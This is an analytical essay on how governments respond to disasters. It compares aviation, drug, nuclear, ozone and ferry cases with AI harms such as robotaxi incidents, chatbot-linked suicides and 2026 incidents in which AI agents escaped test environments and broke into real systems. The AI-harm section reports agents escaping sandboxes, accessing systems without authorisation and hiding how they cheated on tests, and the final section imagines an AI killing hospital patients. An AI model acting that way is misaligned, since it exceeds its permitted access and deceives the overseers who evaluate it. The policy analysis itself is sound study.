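Eight days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, reminded pilots how to handle a fault of this kind. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff and very critical of both Boeing and the FAA, Boeing officials told a pilots' union in November that the fix might take about six weeks. They did not mention that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the same problem in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result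 catastrophic. The report also says that in February 2019 the FAA's head of safety described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off" and blamed it on poor flying.

In December 2018, the FAA's engineers estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the 737 MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so it was not knowingly accepting anything like 2,900 deaths, though the committee presents the estimate as evidence that it gambled with the public's safety. The forecast amounted to one crash every two years in a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The fleet averaged a little over 300 aircraft between the two crashes, so by the FAA's estimate the chance of another crash in that period was only about 1%.

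On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Either the FAA had been extremely unlucky or it had far underestimated the risk of a crash. The engineers had assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly to the fault, which the committee considered much too optimistic.

The next day, China told its airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX because the crash appeared similar to Lion Air's, Goh reported at Firstpost. Chinese airlines had 97 of the aircraft, but FlightGlobal notes that other countries could still dismiss the decision as political. By 12 March, Australia, Singapore, Britain and the European Union's regulator had followed. That evening, the FAA said it still had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded it early on 13 March.

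Later that morning Boeing showed FAA officials the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, a position in which MCAS can operate. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX that afternoon. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites as its reasons the similarities between the crashes and the possibility of a shared cause.

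Evidence of a pattern seems to have mattered more than the additional deaths. The FAA resisted grounding the plane for three days after 157 people had died, then grounded it within hours of seeing the data. Other groundings support this interpretation. In 1979 the FAA grounded the DC-10 after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people, but only once inspectors had found cracks in other DC-10s. In 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures that killed nobody.

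But officials are likely to cite evidence whatever their real motives. By 13 March, the FAA was almost the only major regulator still allowing the aircraft to fly. Most of the others had banned it before anyone could compare the flight data, when they knew little more than that two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed within minutes of takeoff.

Deaths also helped reveal the pattern of malfunctions. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same malfunction on another flight, but the crew landed safely and no planes were grounded. If the Ethiopian pilots had also landed safely, regulators might have treated their flight as another maintenance problem.

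The grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. In December, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers. The agency also seems to have become quicker to act. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight without killing anyone, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day.

### Drug disasters and policy windows

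A regulator can ground an aircraft with a single order, but changing a law takes much more. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that it requires a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics at the same time. He called the short period when this happens a policy window, and the people who use it to push their proposals policy entrepreneurs. The earthquake engineers Birkland described are an example.

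In 1937 an American company, Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. The company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No law required the company to test the mixture, and it killed about 100 people, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

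Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, less than a year after the first deaths. The act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Reformers had been trying to replace the old law since 1933, and much of the bill already existed. The deaths helped the bill pass and led Congress to add the safety requirement.

The response to thalidomide was even less proportionate to the harm. Doctors in many countries prescribed this sedative to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s. As a result, about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations, and many died. The United States had only about 17 cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety.

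Even so, Congress tightened the law in October 1962, a few months after newspapers reported how narrowly the country had escaped. Companies now had to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The harm from thalidomide had nothing to do with whether it worked as a sedative, and supporters had wanted the reform for other reasons. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble until the scandal revived it.

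West Germany, where thalidomide had harmed thousands of children, strengthened its rules on drug testing in 1964 but did not pass a law requiring proof that drugs worked until 1976. The United States acted first despite having fewer victims. It already had an agency with the power to refuse a drug, and a senator already had a bill to tighten drug regulation.

Policy windows are easier to identify in hindsight, because once a law passes we can always say that the politics must have been favourable. The idea is more useful when we can check beforehand whether a solution exists and who is promoting it, as was possible in both American cases.

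### Chernobyl and Fukushima

International agreements are even harder to reach, because they cannot bind a country that refuses to join. Yet governments adopted two binding conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. One requires a country to warn others about a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across its borders. The other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

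About 30 people, mostly plant workers and firefighters, had died from the Chernobyl accident by then. Experts expected many more deaths from cancer, and fallout had reached much of Europe. The Soviet government had tried to hide the accident. Other countries learned of it when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later, which made it obvious that governments should have a duty to warn one another.

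The Option Space attributes much of the agreement's speed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. Without it, Cold War rivals would first have had to agree on who should host the talks. By comparison, the UN convention on the law of the sea took nine years to negotiate. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents in 1984 and 1985, so its members already had a starting point.

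But governments could also agree quickly because the conventions required little of them. Neither sets safety standards for reactors or lets foreign inspectors in. A binding treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. Similarly, after SARS and COVID-19, governments agreed more readily to share information than to give up control over vaccines.

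Three Mile Island produced no treaty, although foreign governments followed it closely. Its radiation did not cross a border, and American regulators could correct the faults it exposed on their own. It still influenced the response to Chernobyl. When the world's nuclear operators formed an association after 1986, they modelled its inspections on those of INPO, the body the American industry had set up after Three Mile Island. A preventive response can therefore spread to other countries years later, after another accident makes them want it.

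In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Experts gave the accident the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, though the earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people. This time the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland proposed stricter binding rules for reactors, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration with no legal force.

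The difference in deaths between Chernobyl and Fukushima is too small to explain this. Much of Fukushima's radiation drifted over the Pacific, so other countries suffered less. Governments had also already dealt with the simplest problem, the lack of any duty to warn. The remaining proposals would have required them to spend more money and give up some control over their own reactors.

Some countries responded very strongly to Fukushima. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government told operators to take Germany's oldest reactors offline. That summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. The accident had killed nobody in Germany, and German reactors faced no comparable danger from tsunamis.

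Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement that dated from the 1970s and had grown after Chernobyl. An earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had delayed the phase-out only months before the Fukushima accident. An important regional election was due two weeks after the accident. France, which relied far more on nuclear power, kept its reactors running. Both countries were reacting to the same accident, so its death toll can't explain why they responded so differently.

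### The ozone hole

Governments can also respond to deaths that nobody has counted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. This layer blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Industry lobbied against regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a binding agreement to cut CFC production. Countries have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

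Nobody could attribute a particular death to the ozone hole, but the US Environmental Protection Agency had forecast that, without controls, ozone loss would eventually cause more than 3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. As with the 2007 pandemic plan, officials were responding to expected deaths.

According to The Option Space, the discovery of the ozone hole had such a large effect because the preparations were already complete. The UN Environment Programme had organised negotiations, and governments had adopted a general treaty on the ozone layer two months before scientists announced the hole. DuPont, a leading manufacturer of CFCs, saw a profitable market in substitutes and had switched to supporting regulation. US Secretary of State George Shultz helped win over an administration that usually opposed new rules.

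The ozone hole may have contributed less to the Montreal Protocol than is usually thought. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had little direct influence on the talks, because scientists had not yet established that CFCs were the cause. It could still have increased public concern and weakened the opposition. But if Benedick is right, this warning event contributed less to the treaty than years of research and negotiation did.

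### Deadly accidents that changed little

Two ferry disasters in 1987 show how weak the connection between death toll and reform can be. In March the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people, most of them British. In December the *Doña Paz*, a badly overcrowded ferry in the Philippines, collided with an oil tanker and caught fire. About 4,400 people died, more than in any other peacetime disaster at sea.

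Governments changed the international rules on ship safety after the less deadly accident. In 1988 they required ferries to have indicators on the bridge showing whether the doors were closed, and they later made shipping companies adopt formal safety management systems. Ten months after the *Doña Paz* sank, its Philippine owner lost another ferry, and hundreds of people died. The company lost another in 2008, and about 800 people died.

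The reason is partly legal, since the main treaty on ship safety covers international voyages and the *Doña Paz* was travelling between Philippine ports. There was also no simple remedy. An indicator light could prevent a repeat of the Zeebrugge accident, but the *Doña Paz* was already breaking the rules on overcrowding. Safer ferries would have required honest inspectors, more ships, and perhaps higher fares for mostly poor passengers.

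### Conditions that favour reform

The Option Space concludes that international agreements are more likely when an institution is ready to organise them, the cause is clear, harm crosses borders, a solution is available and governments' interests align. Most of these conditions also seem to matter for national reforms, though not equally.

Reform was easier in several of these cases because the public agreed on what or who had caused the event. Scientists could trace fallout to Chernobyl and doctors could trace deaths to a particular bottle of medicine, whereas governments still dispute how COVID-19 began. But reform can begin before the cause is fully understood. Negotiators in Montreal agreed to limit CFCs before scientists had explained the ozone hole, perhaps because substitutes had lowered the cost of acting early.

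In nearly every successful case, a remedy was ready beforehand, such as the drug bills or the IAEA's guidelines. Many also had an institution able to act, but that isn't enough. The IAEA was stronger in 2011 than in 1986 yet produced a weaker agreement, and the World Health Organization's existence did not prevent years of argument after COVID-19. Harm that crosses borders matters mainly for treaties, since the United States reformed its nuclear industry without any such harm.

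Governments may also respond more strongly when the people who decide are themselves in danger, though The Option Space doesn't list this factor. Legislators and their families fly on airliners and take medicines, but few of them travel on overcrowded ferries. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The next year a leak at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital and killed nobody. In 1986 Congress required companies to tell nearby communities about dangerous chemicals. Both leaks contributed to the law, so it is unclear what Congress would have done if only people in India had been in danger. Thinner news coverage of poor countries could produce the same pattern even if legislators weren't acting out of self-interest.

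All these conclusions depend on which accidents people remember. Three Mile Island is famous partly because so much followed from it. Far fewer people have heard of the Banqiao dam in China, which collapsed in 1975. The floods killed at least 26,000 people, and the government kept the details secret for years. The Option Space uses well-documented cases that people often mention in debates about AI, and this selection favours events with visible consequences.

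Suppose 1,000 accidents met all five conditions and 50 led to reform. If historians wrote only about those 50, the conditions would appear in every case they studied and seem to guarantee reform, although reform had followed only one time in 20. Five conditions are also a lot to test on a handful of events, especially when the person judging whether interests were "aligned" already knows whether reform followed.

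Comparing similar accidents, such as the two ferry disasters or the two 737 MAX crashes, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because those pairs are well known for their contrasts. A few famous cases can still disprove a general rule. Three Mile Island shows that major reform can happen without deaths, and the *Doña Paz* shows that thousands of deaths don't guarantee it. To find out how often deadlier accidents lead to reform, researchers would have to list every accident above a certain size before looking at what followed, as Nohrstedt and colleagues did for natural disasters.

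## How governments and the public have responded to harms from AI

Outside war, no single accident involving AI has killed as many people as an airliner crash, so past incidents can't show how governments would react to thousands of deaths. Incidents that killed one person can still be compared with incidents that killed nobody. The times in the table are counted from the event, except for the 2026 break-ins, where they are counted from disclosure.

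| Case | Harm | First official action | First binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, March 2018 | One pedestrian killed | Federal crash investigation, the next day | Arizona suspended testing after 8 days |
| Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 | One pedestrian seriously injured | Federal safety investigation, after 2 weeks | California suspended its permits after 22 days |
| Sewell Setzer's suicide, February 2024 | One death | Texas inquiry, after 9 months | New York and California laws, after 14 and 20 months |
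| Adam Raine's suicide, April 2025 | One death | State and federal inquiries, after 5 months | California's Adam's Law, after 17 months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unauthorised access | White House said it was monitoring, after 2 days | None yet; California sued after nearly 4 months |
| Break-ins by other companies' models, 2026 | Unauthorised access | Calls in Congress for hearings, within days | None reported |
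| Waymo robotaxis, November 2026 | None | California barred them from freeways, after 6 days | The same order |

Officials who could already suspend a permit acted within about three weeks, whether or not anyone had died, but new laws took more than a year, even after a child had died.

### Self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

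Traffic crashes killed more than 6,000 pedestrians in the United States that year. Herzberg's death drew a much stronger reaction than most of those deaths, probably because of its signal value. The preventive response was weaker. A bill on self-driving cars that the House had passed in 2017 stalled in the Senate, and federal regulators did not require companies to report crashes until 2021. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

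More deaths did not bring faster action against Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. The first known American death in a car using Autopilot was in May 2016. Federal investigators eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add warnings and controls. Likely one reason for the delay is that officials could blame each crash on the driver.

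In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later. The department said one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then halted driverless rides across the country, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

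California acted even faster against Waymo, although nobody had been hurt. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless taxis entered a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too.

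As with the Boeing 737 MAX, a repeated fault seems to have prompted the order. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on 18 May. The company paused freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles and updated their software, but the problem came back within four months of freeway rides resuming. A video of a Waymo car evading the police also drew more than 3.3 million views.

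The DMV could impose a milder penalty than in 2023, because rules it adopted in April 2026 let it restrict only part of a company's service. Waymo could therefore keep providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Officials have less reason to wait for an injury when they can bar a company from freeways alone than when they must either suspend its whole service or do nothing.

California's DMV blocked Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after incidents in construction zones, because of the danger that a car would eventually hit a construction worker. The number of injuries would have been a poor reason for the order, since Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order has no end date. Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show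 that they can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Suicides linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over harm from chatbots, many involving children.

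Suicide usually has several causes, and it is hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed. Character.AI settled with Setzer's family and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided the question in those cases. Legislators acted while the question was still open. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots* (2025) reported that Garcia campaigned for SB 243, a California bill that would require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025.

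Hours later, Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill. It would have kept chatbots away from minors unless companies could ensure that the bots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. The deaths had by then been enough to pass only the milder law.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a stronger law, Adam's Law, named after Raine. It requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a companion chatbot. By default, it also limits a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, though parents can change these settings, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*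 (2026).

Many other states have acted too. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 had passed laws on chatbots by June 2026. In *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, Tulfo and Liu (2026) counted 464 bills since 2025 on chatbots and the use of AI in health care, and said that lawsuits over children's deaths had helped prompt them. A sponsor of a Washington State bill told a hearing that she wanted to prevent a death like one that had already happened elsewhere, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA considers requiring AI companies to add mental health safeguards*.

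As with gun laws after mass shootings, the number of these laws doesn't show how much they protect people, and some may do little. Colorado's excludes 12 categories of chatbot, and critics told NPR that this might exempt ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado woman whose 13-year-old daughter died in 2023 after using Character.AI, expected to help with the bill, but its sponsors introduced it without her input. A person familiar with the drafting said that Google had worked on it. Oregon's law is easier to enforce because individuals can sue for $1,000 per violation from January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

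In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their companion chatbots. Congress has moved more slowly. A Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, in April 2026, but by June the full Senate had not scheduled a vote. On 29 June the House passed a package of child safety measures, including some on chatbots. Senators who wanted a stricter duty on companies rejected the House's approach, and another senator, who thought that duty threatened free speech, blocked their bill, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

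States have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, alleging among other things that a gunman had asked ChatGPT for advice before killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. By November at least eight states were suing the company over harm from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). British Columbia has sued it over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

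### Models that broke into real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in injured nobody. The head of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, later told senators that about 700 agents took part and that some had spent days hiding how they cheated on their tests. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

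The federal government responded quickly but imposed no restrictions. On 23 July the White House said it was monitoring the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch* reported that within days members of Congress had introduced one bill to let officials shut down dangerous models and another to require independent security tests before release. Two weeks after the disclosure, the administration was still relying on voluntary tests and had not published their details. Critics in both parties blamed President Trump's ties to the technology industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*.

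A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September about threats from AI agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their agents cause. Others worried that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley said he was introducing a bill to make companies liable for agents they had designed recklessly, but it was unclear when he would do so.

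California responded more forcefully. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, issued a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

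The subpoena could compel OpenAI to provide information, but the lawsuit will not restrict the company unless a judge orders it to change its practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities the state is suing, the penalties would come to only $400,000, but it could count violations in ways that produce a far larger sum.

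Other companies' models have also entered real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September 2026. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN and The Indian Express. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported that after Anthropic's first disclosure, Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings and urged Congress to pass her AI oversight bill. These incidents seem to have drawn less official action than the one at Hugging Face, perhaps because they involved fewer agents and came later.

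### Did the deaths make the difference?

By late 2026, deaths linked to chatbots had led to many new laws, while the break-ins had led to none. This is weaker evidence than it seems that legislators respond to deaths, because they had far more time to respond to the deaths than to the break-ins. Most state legislatures had already finished their 2026 sessions when OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

It is fairer to compare the responses from when the public learned of each harm. In the four months after Garcia's lawsuit made Setzer's death widely known, Texas opened an inquiry into Character.AI and other platforms, and a California senator introduced SB 243. In the four months after the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress introduced several bills and held a hearing, and California sued. Officials responded to the break-in at least as quickly as they did to Setzer's death,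 but it is too early to say whether they will pass fewer laws.

The deaths seem to have influenced what legislators said and did. Bereaved parents testified, sponsors mentioned particular teenagers, and California named a law after one. This fits the identifiable victim effect, in which people respond more strongly to a specific victim than to a statistic, such as OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its users discuss possible suicide plans or intent in a given week, which would be about 1.2 million people. But politicians may also use a victim's story to promote a bill they already wanted.

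The places where people died don't match the places that passed laws. Florida, where Setzer lived, was not among the 11 states with chatbot laws in June 2026, but Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska were. The deaths may still have had an effect, because legislators everywhere could read about Setzer and Raine, but we can't measure it by comparing states, the way researchers did with mass shootings.

The age of the victims may matter as much as whether anyone died. In August 2025, attorneys general from 45 states and territories wrote to 12 AI companies after reports of sexual conversations between chatbots and children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. No deaths had prompted the letter. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of only 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General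 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

Adults have also died after using chatbots. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Floridian, died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a relationship with Google's Gemini, and his family is suing. Yet the strongest parts of Adam's Law protect only children. Restrictions on what adults can discuss would face more objections about free speech and personal choice, so the difference may reflect what legislators think they can pass more than how much they care about adults' deaths.

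The speed of the response has depended more on whether a regulator already had authority than on whether anyone had died. California requires a permit for driverless cars, so its DMV could restrict Waymo. Companies don't need a permit to offer a chatbot or test an AI model, so officials had to investigate, sue or write new laws. The federal government has also used existing powers when nobody had died. According to FedScoop, the Trump administration used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns.

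Clear liability explains less about these responses. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, but it was unclear which laws applied. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the Senate hearing, said that negligence and consumer protection laws might cover such incidents, but that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent. Liability for chatbots was also uncertain. Character.AI had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected it from Garcia's lawsuit. Legislators still passed laws on chatbots, and the uncertainty may have been one reason they did.

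Having a remedy ready seems to have helped more. Many states copied SB 243, and legislators had been working on online safety for children for years. Reminders and crisis referrals also cost companies little. Rules that could delay or shut down the most advanced models would cost far more and are more disputed. Newsom vetoed one such bill in 2024, though he has since told state officials to develop new proposals, including a possible "kill switch", according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026).

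Legislators can also act before anyone is harmed. In 2025 California and New York passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws are weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed, but they came before the Hugging Face break-in and were prompted more by forecasts of disaster than by deaths.

### Public opinion

Polls give only weak evidence about how these incidents changed public opinion, because pollsters seldom asked the same question before and after. The American Automobile Association did so for the Uber crash, and found that the share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. A Tesla driver using Autopilot had also died in a widely reported crash in March 2018. The share was still 71% in early 2019, but it had been 78% at the start of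 2017, so Herzberg's death may mainly have reversed a recent decline in fear.

Most American voters already wanted AI regulation before the Hugging Face break-in. In May 2026, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% wanted regulations to put the public interest ahead of innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Republicans were only slightly less likely than Democrats to put the public interest first.

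Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that about half of voters polled after the break-in said AI was moving too fast. In another poll, 74% wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 77%, because a person can think regulation is urgent without wanting a new agency. By September voters had also heard that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over the danger of losing control of AI, and that the company's chief executive had called for slower development. Even a real change in opinion might therefore have had little to do with the break-in.

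Researchers have tested how support for regulating AI depends on the harm it does, but they varied unemployment rather than deaths. Social Europe describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that gave people different scenarios for AI at work. Demand for strict regulation was highest when AI destroyed jobs without increasing profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. The scenarios shifted opinion on both the left and the right.

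The result suggests that people consider what AI does when they judge how strictly it should be regulated. It doesn't show whether they would distinguish between an accident that killed ten people and one that killed 10,000. Many people also wanted regulation whatever the scenario. In every country, most people supported an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. With support already that high, a deadly accident might have less effect on how many people want regulation than on how much they care about it when they vote.

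## Forecasts and arguments about a deadly AI disaster

AI has not yet caused a disaster that killed thousands of people at once, so people have to judge how governments would respond to one from forecasts, general arguments and comparisons with other disasters. Many people who worry about AI expect a warning shot to come first and persuade governments to act, but others who are just as worried think this hope is mistaken.

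### Why a deadly event might bring strong action

People often ignore a danger they know about until something makes it concrete. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an example from its author's life. The author knew a habit was unhealthy but kept it up until a routine blood test showed a high level of triglycerides, a type of fat. The result made the harm feel real, and the habit changed almost immediately. A disaster could have the same effect on legislators who have heard that AI might be dangerous but have never seen it kill anyone.

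The blood test hurt nobody, though, so the example is better support for the claim that evidence persuades people than for the claim that deaths do. The test also concerned the author's own health, and a stranger's result would probably have had much less effect.

Some people expect politicians to act on AI because it could kill them too. After most disasters, politicians were unlikely to be among the next victims, so they could wait to act. An AI that escaped human control might kill everyone. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and on this view, politicians who understood the danger of AI would treat it like a possible war and might not need a disaster to persuade them.

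But governments first responded to nuclear weapons by building them, partly because they feared an enemy would do so first. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the terms. Politicians who become convinced that AI is extremely powerful might also race to build it.

A participant in one online debate argued that a disaster would change policy only if it killed 10 to 50% of working-age people with political influence, directly or through the upheaval that followed, because legislators could ignore deaths among the elderly. The same share of all working-age Americans would be roughly 20 million to 100 million people. The participant imagined AI disabling banks, power grids and pipelines for so long that people starved, and thought even this unlikely.

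Governments don't generally need nearly that many deaths to act. The United States overhauled nuclear regulation after an accident that killed nobody. But stationing inspectors at power plants costs far less than stopping the development of a technology that large companies and armies depend on. The number of deaths needed to prompt such an expensive measure could be much higher, and no past disaster has tested it.

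### COVID-19 as a precedent

Nate Soares thinks the response to COVID-19 is a bad sign. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. In early 2021 he advised people who worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as practice. One goal was an international ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought a ban should be fairly easy to achieve, because few scientists do this research and governments often fund it. By 2022 he believed that campaigners had achieved almost nothing. Restricting AI would be much harder, since whole industries expect to profit from it.

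Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated the argument in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They acknowledged that the US government by then seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, but they saw little international coordination and thought the subject had become so political that a ban might be harder to achieve than before the pandemic.

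Critics reply that COVID-19 is only one case, and that a government that handles one problem badly can handle another well. The US government responded forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments have also acted without waiting for a catastrophe. The United States helped to secure nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union and set up a system to track asteroids, and many governments had computers repaired before the year 2000.

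People who share Soares's view answer that AI is a harder problem than any of these. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and earn no money for their owners. More powerful AI could keep making its developers richer until it reached a dangerous level that nobody could identify in advance.

COVID-19 is also a poor test of how governments respond when they know what caused a disaster. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, so a politician could reasonably doubt that restricting laboratories would have prevented the pandemic. COVID-19 is therefore a better precedent for an AI disaster with a disputed cause than for one that a company admitted its system had caused.

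### Recognising a warning

The founder of an American group that calls for a pause in AI development objects to relying on warning shots at all. The founder argues that it is wrong to hope for a disaster, because that means hoping people will die, and that a disaster would achieve little unless people already understood the danger.

The campaigner imagines an AI that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. Each hospital would look for its own explanation, such as a power cut or a faulty software update. Some families might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on another explanation. Some people might argue about whether the hospitals should have kept patients that ill alive.

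This scenario may be too pessimistic, because regulators connected the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes within days. But they knew which aircraft model had crashed, whereas investigators might not know at first that the hospitals used the same AI.

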